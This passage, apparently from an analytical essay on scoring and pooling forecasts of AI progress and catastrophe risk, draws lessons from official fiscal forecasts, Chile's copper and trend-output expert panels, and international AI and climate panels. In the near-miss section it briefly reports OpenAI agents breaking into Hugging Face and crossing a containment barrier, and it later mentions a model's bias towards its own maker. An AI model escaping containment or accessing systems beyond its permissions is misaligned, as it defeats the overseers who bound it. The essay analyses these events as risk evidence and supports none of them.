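The scenario was therefore too fast for 2025, and the same forecasters' later, slower projections now look too slow for 2026. The evidence for the second miss is weaker because the outcome is itself an uncertain estimate from METR, most of whose team thought it could be as low as 1.3 before separating out AI's share.

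### Company leaders

Among company leaders' forecasts that have come due, the dates have tended to be too early. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. "Smarter" has no agreed test, but Negele and colleagues, reviewing evidence up to November 2025, noted that Claude could not reliably run a small vending machine business. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, without specifying whose code. Six months later this was not true of the software industry, though Amodei said that autumn that it was true inside Anthropic.

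Their larger claims are still unresolved. According to *AI 2027*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. LEAP's median expert expects the panel to recognise AGI around 2050, if it ever does. These forecasts are so far apart that one group will be badly wrong, provided that everyone accepts the same definition of AGI.

### Forecasts of rare catastrophes

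Risk projections are much harder to score, because the event may never happen or may happen only once. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a 90% chance under the first forecast and a 35% chance under the second, so they would favour the lower forecast by only 2.6 to 1. For forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, the ratio would be only 1.1 to 1. A forecaster who always answers zero has a perfect Brier score until a catastrophe occurs. A proper scoring rule would then penalize that forecast, but nobody could apply it after human extinction.

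One substitute is to trust people about rare events if they forecast ordinary ones well. In the 2022 tournament, however, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so there is no basis yet for favouring either the more worried or the less worried forecasters. Another batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030 and may be more informative.

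Forecasters can also predict intermediate indicators, such as whether a model will cross a capability threshold. These resolve within a year or two, and forecasters' estimates have been too low on the ones about weapons. But an indicator tests only part of a risk estimate. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will automate research, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does, that path adds 1% to the total risk. Whether automation happens tests only the 50%. A forecaster who said 50% and 20% would get the same score, despite estimating a risk ten times as high.

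Many of the disagreements are about that second step. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much acceleration and harm they would expect after particular hypothetical test results. Answering in advance commits people to an interpretation, which makes a bad result harder to explain away afterwards. But the answers don't provide a way to score estimates of the chance of catastrophe itself.

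Near misses provide evidence about the chance of a rare disaster. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied incidents at power plants and estimated how likely each was to end in damage to the reactor core, given what had already failed. If 1,000 reactor-years produced five incidents, each with a 1 in 500 chance of core damage, the implied rate would be (5 × 1/500) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Analysts can check and update an estimate like this without waiting for a meltdown.

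The method needs a good model of how an accident unfolds, which AI researchers, unlike nuclear engineers, do not have. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they crossed a barrier that was supposed to contain them. Nobody can say whether the chance of that incident becoming a catastrophe was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, a 10,000-fold difference in the implied risk. The rate at one level of capability may also be a poor guide to the rate at the next, since a more capable model could defeat safeguards that stopped the last one.

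Counts of near misses also depend on someone noticing and reporting them. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a careless one and may look more dangerous. Comparing companies would require a shared definition of an incident, a legal duty to report incidents, and figures on how much of each company's AI activity was monitored.

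## Using several outside forecasts instead of one

Readers can compare a projection with outside forecasts long before anyone can check it against what happened. A minister or developer also finds it harder to sway ten forecasters than one. Pooling the forecasts, usually by averaging them, reduces the effect of each forecaster's mistakes, unless they all make the same one.

### What averaging removes

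A forecaster's error can come from an interest in the result, from a mistake that everyone shares, or from chance. Averaging many forecasts removes most of the chance errors. It removes the effect of interests only if they pull in different directions, and it does nothing about shared mistakes. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has a standard deviation of

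σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose again that five honest evaluators estimate how much AI has sped up a developer's research, and that each estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ = 0.4. A developer that hires the evaluator with the lowest estimate gets a figure about 0.47 too low on average. The average of all five estimates has no such bias, and its standard deviation is 0.18 if their errors are unrelated. If all five start from the same company data and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 0.31, and a thousand more evaluators would lower it only to 0.28.

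A developer that wants to stay below a threshold and a campaign group that wants strict rules are likely to skew their estimates in opposite directions, so the average may be close to the truth. Three consultants who all want work from the developer will skew theirs in the same direction, so averaging their reports won't remove the bias.

### Private forecasts as a check on governments

Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, examined whether private forecasters share governments' optimism about budgets. They compared each official forecast with the average private forecast from within two months of it, using data from Consensus Economics, which surveys private forecasters every month. The data cover 26 countries, mostly up to 2013. Positive errors mean that a forecast was too optimistic.

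| Forecast | Average official error | Average private error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Growth, one year ahead (points) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Growth, two years ahead (points) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.14 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but private growth forecasts two years ahead were nearly as over-optimistic as the official ones.

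Private forecasters differed most clearly from euro-area governments at the EU's 3% deficit limit. They did not share governments' reluctance to forecast a deficit above it, and when they forecast a breach they were usually right. They did not risk an EU reprimand and had no budget to defend. A minister who only wanted to impress voters would have understated forecast deficits at every level, so the shortage of government forecasts just above 3% suggests that governments were trying to avoid the EU's procedure for excessive deficits.

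Frankel and Schreger had no private budget forecasts for Greece, Ireland, Portugal or Spain, so this comparison rests mainly on France, Germany and Italy. Private forecasters did worse than the government in some countries. In Britain, their forecasts of the next year's budget were too optimistic by 1.49% of GDP on average, compared with 0.49% for the government's forecasts.

The gap between official and private forecasts also helped predict errors in the official ones. Two years ahead, each additional 1% of GDP in the gap was associated with about 1% of GDP more error in the official budget forecast. One year ahead, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. The gap was better at identifying habitually optimistic governments than their worst years. Greece's government forecast faster growth than private forecasters in 11 years out of 12. A government equally likely to be above or below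 them would do that about three times in a thousand.

This comparison is attractive for AI risk because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. If a developer's risk estimates were lower than those of disinterested forecasters in 11 reports out of 12, readers would have good reason to suspect the developer of shading its estimates. Both sides would have to estimate the same quantity, and the outsiders would need enough information to disagree. The comparison would still miss an error that everyone made. Private forecasters and governments both failed to foresee the 2008–09 crisis.

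### Chile's expert panels

Chile has gone further and put outsiders' forecasts into its budget rule. Copper is its main export, so the government's income from mining taxes and from Codelco, the state copper company, rises and falls with the price. Since 2001 the rule has tied spending to structural revenue, which is what the government would collect if the economy were on its long-run trend and copper were at its long-run price:

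spending = structural revenue − target for the structural balance

Suppose revenue in a boom is 24% of GDP, 2 percentage points of which are temporary. Structural revenue is then 22%, and a government with a target of −1% (a small deficit) can spend 23%. A minister who could raise the assumed copper price could relabel temporary revenue as structural and spend it. Chile therefore gets its estimates of the copper price and trend output from two panels of outside experts, one for each.

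Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2026), a decree from Chile's finance ministry, sets out the current procedure. Qualified experts sign up on a public register. The minister appoints at least 20 to each panel and can ask the country's independent fiscal council for candidates. Members are unpaid and serve for up to six years at a time. Ministers, members of congress and most state employees cannot serve, but employees of private mining companies can. The minister can replace a member who makes large, systematic errors, after consulting the council.

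The ministry can also consult a panel again outside the yearly round, but it must first give its reasons to the council, which has five working days to write a non-binding opinion. Otherwise a minister who disliked an estimate could keep asking for new ones until a panel produced one the minister preferred.

In 2026, 24 experts forecast the copper price for each year from 2027 to 2036. Chile's budget office, Dipres, averaged each expert's ten figures, dropped the highest and lowest of the 24 averages, and averaged the other 22. The result was 537 US cents a pound, according to the office's minutes, *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026). Individual experts' averages ranged from 415 to 631.

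Dropping the extreme forecasts limits how far one person can move the result. If an expert whose real forecast was 520 cents had submitted 1,000, a simple average would have risen by 20 cents. Under the Chilean method, the office would have discarded the 1,000, and the result would have risen by only about 5 cents. If five experts had exaggerated together, the office would have discarded only one of their forecasts.

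The office publishes every forecast with the expert's reasoning but not their name. Anonymity makes it harder to put pressure on the experts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their track records.

The trend output panel is less independent. According to Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del PIB No Minero Tendencial 2026* (2026), 25 experts forecast output outside mining, unemployment and inflation in August 2026. The finance ministry averaged their answers in the same way, then ran them through its own statistical model to get trend growth of 2.6% for 2027. For later years the experts estimated trend growth themselves, using a method the ministry prescribed. The ministry publishes its code, so outsiders can find flaws in the model, but any flaw would affect the whole panel's result.

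### How the panels have held up

In the early years of Chile's system, its budget forecasts avoided the usual optimism, and Frankel, in *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, gave the expert panels much of the credit. However, Fuentes, Schmidt-Hebbel and Soto (2020), in *Fiscal Rule and Public Investment in Chile*, found that projections of trend growth were close to later estimates until 2006 but consistently too high from 2007. Over 2003–2019 they were too high by an average of 0.7 points a year. Fuentes and colleagues suggest that the experts did not foresee a slowdown, relied heavily on past data, and all used the same method.

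Every year from 2001 to 2019, official forecasters projected that the economy would be below its trend the following year, by 2.15% on average. Later estimates put the average gap at 0.05%. If revenue is 20% of GDP and moves in line with output, an error of that size lets a government overspend by about 0.4% of GDP every year.

The copper panel tended to follow recent prices. Its forecasts were too low during the boom of 2004–2013 and too high afterwards. Political pressure is an unlikely explanation, because the low forecasts left ministers with less to spend. In 2025 the panel forecast 438 cents. By May 2026 the price was near 640, after mine accidents and a war involving Iran that the experts had not anticipated, according to La Segunda's *Copper at US$6.4* (2026). The 438 was a forecast of the ten-year average, so it may still prove right. But the next panel's figure was 23% higher, which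 fits the pattern of following recent prices.

The government's largest recent misses came from forecasts that the panels do not make. Torres (2026) finds that Chile easily beat its structural balance target in 2022, then missed it by 0.6% of GDP in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, even though the government had loosened the 2025 target. Torres blames part of the misses on repeated overestimates of revenue. The 2026 budget, for example, assumed that a law against tax evasion would raise 0.73% of GDP. The budget office has since cut that estimate to 0.12%, according to Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026). The council checks how the government adjusts revenue for booms and slumps, but not how it forecasts revenue.

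Chilean ministers can also move the target or change the method. The target fell from a surplus of 1% of GDP in 2001–2007 to deficits of between 1.0% and 1.8% in 2011–2019. In 2009 the finance minister treated temporary tax cuts as an effect of the slump, which made the structural balance look better, and his successor reversed the change. The method that took effect in July 2026 lowers the calculated structural deficit for 2025 from 3.7% of GDP to 3.1%. This time the decree requires the budget office to keep publishing each year's final result under the rules in force at the time, so a later change of method cannot erase a missed target.

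### Two international AI panels

AI has no equivalent of Chile's panels, whose numbers go straight into a rule. The nearest counterparts are international groups of experts that review the evidence. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain called for the International AI Safety Report, and the British government commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel that "provided technical feedback only", while the chair and the other independent experts, more than 100 in all, had full discretion over the content. Governments could therefore comment on the text through their nominees but could not remove any of it.

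Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members for the 2026 edition. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists China, India, Japan and most large European countries, but not the United States. An American nominee could not have changed the text, but the lack of one makes the report easier for American officials to ignore, which matters because most leading developers are American.

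The report still depends in some ways on the UK government, because its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, part of a department that also promotes the AI industry. The writers' freedom also gives their own opinions more influence, and Bengio is well known for warning about AI's dangers.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and the United States voted against the appointments. Governments therefore have a say in who sits on the panel, though members serve in a personal capacity.

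Before the UN settled the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed giving governments more control over the text. Experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and a council of 40 countries would approve it. Any country could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. Morse and colleagues argued that countries would take the findings more seriously if they could influence them. They also wanted the experts to include every credible position on a disputed question, which would show readers how uncertain the answer was.

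### The climate panel's approval process

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments much more power. Delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the scientists who drafted it in the room. One government can therefore hold up a sentence that all the others accept.

Critics say this softens the findings. In 2014 Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed most of the summary's text on the subject because one government or another objected to it. This is good evidence that governments cut awkward material, but not that they changed a scientific estimate. The scientists can resist changes that contradict the underlying chapters. Governments do not edit those chapters line by line, so readers can see what the summary leaves out. Governments also find it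 harder to dispute a sentence they have already approved.

There is less reason to copy this process for AI. Consensus takes time, and models change between yearly reports. A small chance of catastrophe is also easy to negotiate away, because the evidence for it is disputed and some governments have large AI industries to protect. Chile's method keeps disagreement visible, so anyone can see that one expert expected 415 cents and another 631, whereas a negotiated sentence may contain only what nobody objected to.

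### When AI forecasters share their errors

A hundred experts who rely on the same evidence are much less informative than a hundred independent experts. Even if the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, they are about as informative as nine independent experts.

AI forecasters share a lot of evidence because only a developer's staff and a handful of evaluators know how its unreleased models perform. When Lifland and colleagues revised their view of AI progress in November 2026, they used METR's assessment of Anthropic, which itself relied on Anthropic's data. Cotra and the LEAP panel both forecast METR's time horizons. If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are wrong, every forecast that starts from its chart will contain the same error. When three forecasts agree, they may therefore all be interpreting the same measurement.

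AI models are another common source of forecasts. Spiro compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between any two models. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 1.3. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged.

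The comparison with humans may exaggerate the problem. An error on a yes-or-no question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. A fair comparison needs human forecasts of the same questions, measured in the same way. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Even so, pooling them would not have removed their shared tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes". Pooling models from rival companies might at least partly cancel a model's bias towards its own maker, which Betley and colleagues found in Claude.

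There is little evidence so far that AI models have made human forecasters more alike. Spiro followed 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but they were also moving towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the models' separate influence was not statistically significant. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it cannot rule out a modest effect. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and a busy official may be quicker to accept a model's answer.

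The models may have learned their errors from people. Across five subject areas, human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87), though five data points are too few to prove much. If the models did learn their errors from people, an analyst who uses a model to check a human forecast may get back the same mistake and take it for confirmation.

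The organiser of a pool of AI forecasters could ask each one which data and AI models they used, and collect all the forecasts before the forecasters see one another's. Adding someone who works from company revenues or electricity use would help the pool more than adding another person who extrapolates METR's chart. After a few dozen short-run questions have resolved, the organiser could measure how closely the forecasters' errors match and give less weight to those who duplicate each other.
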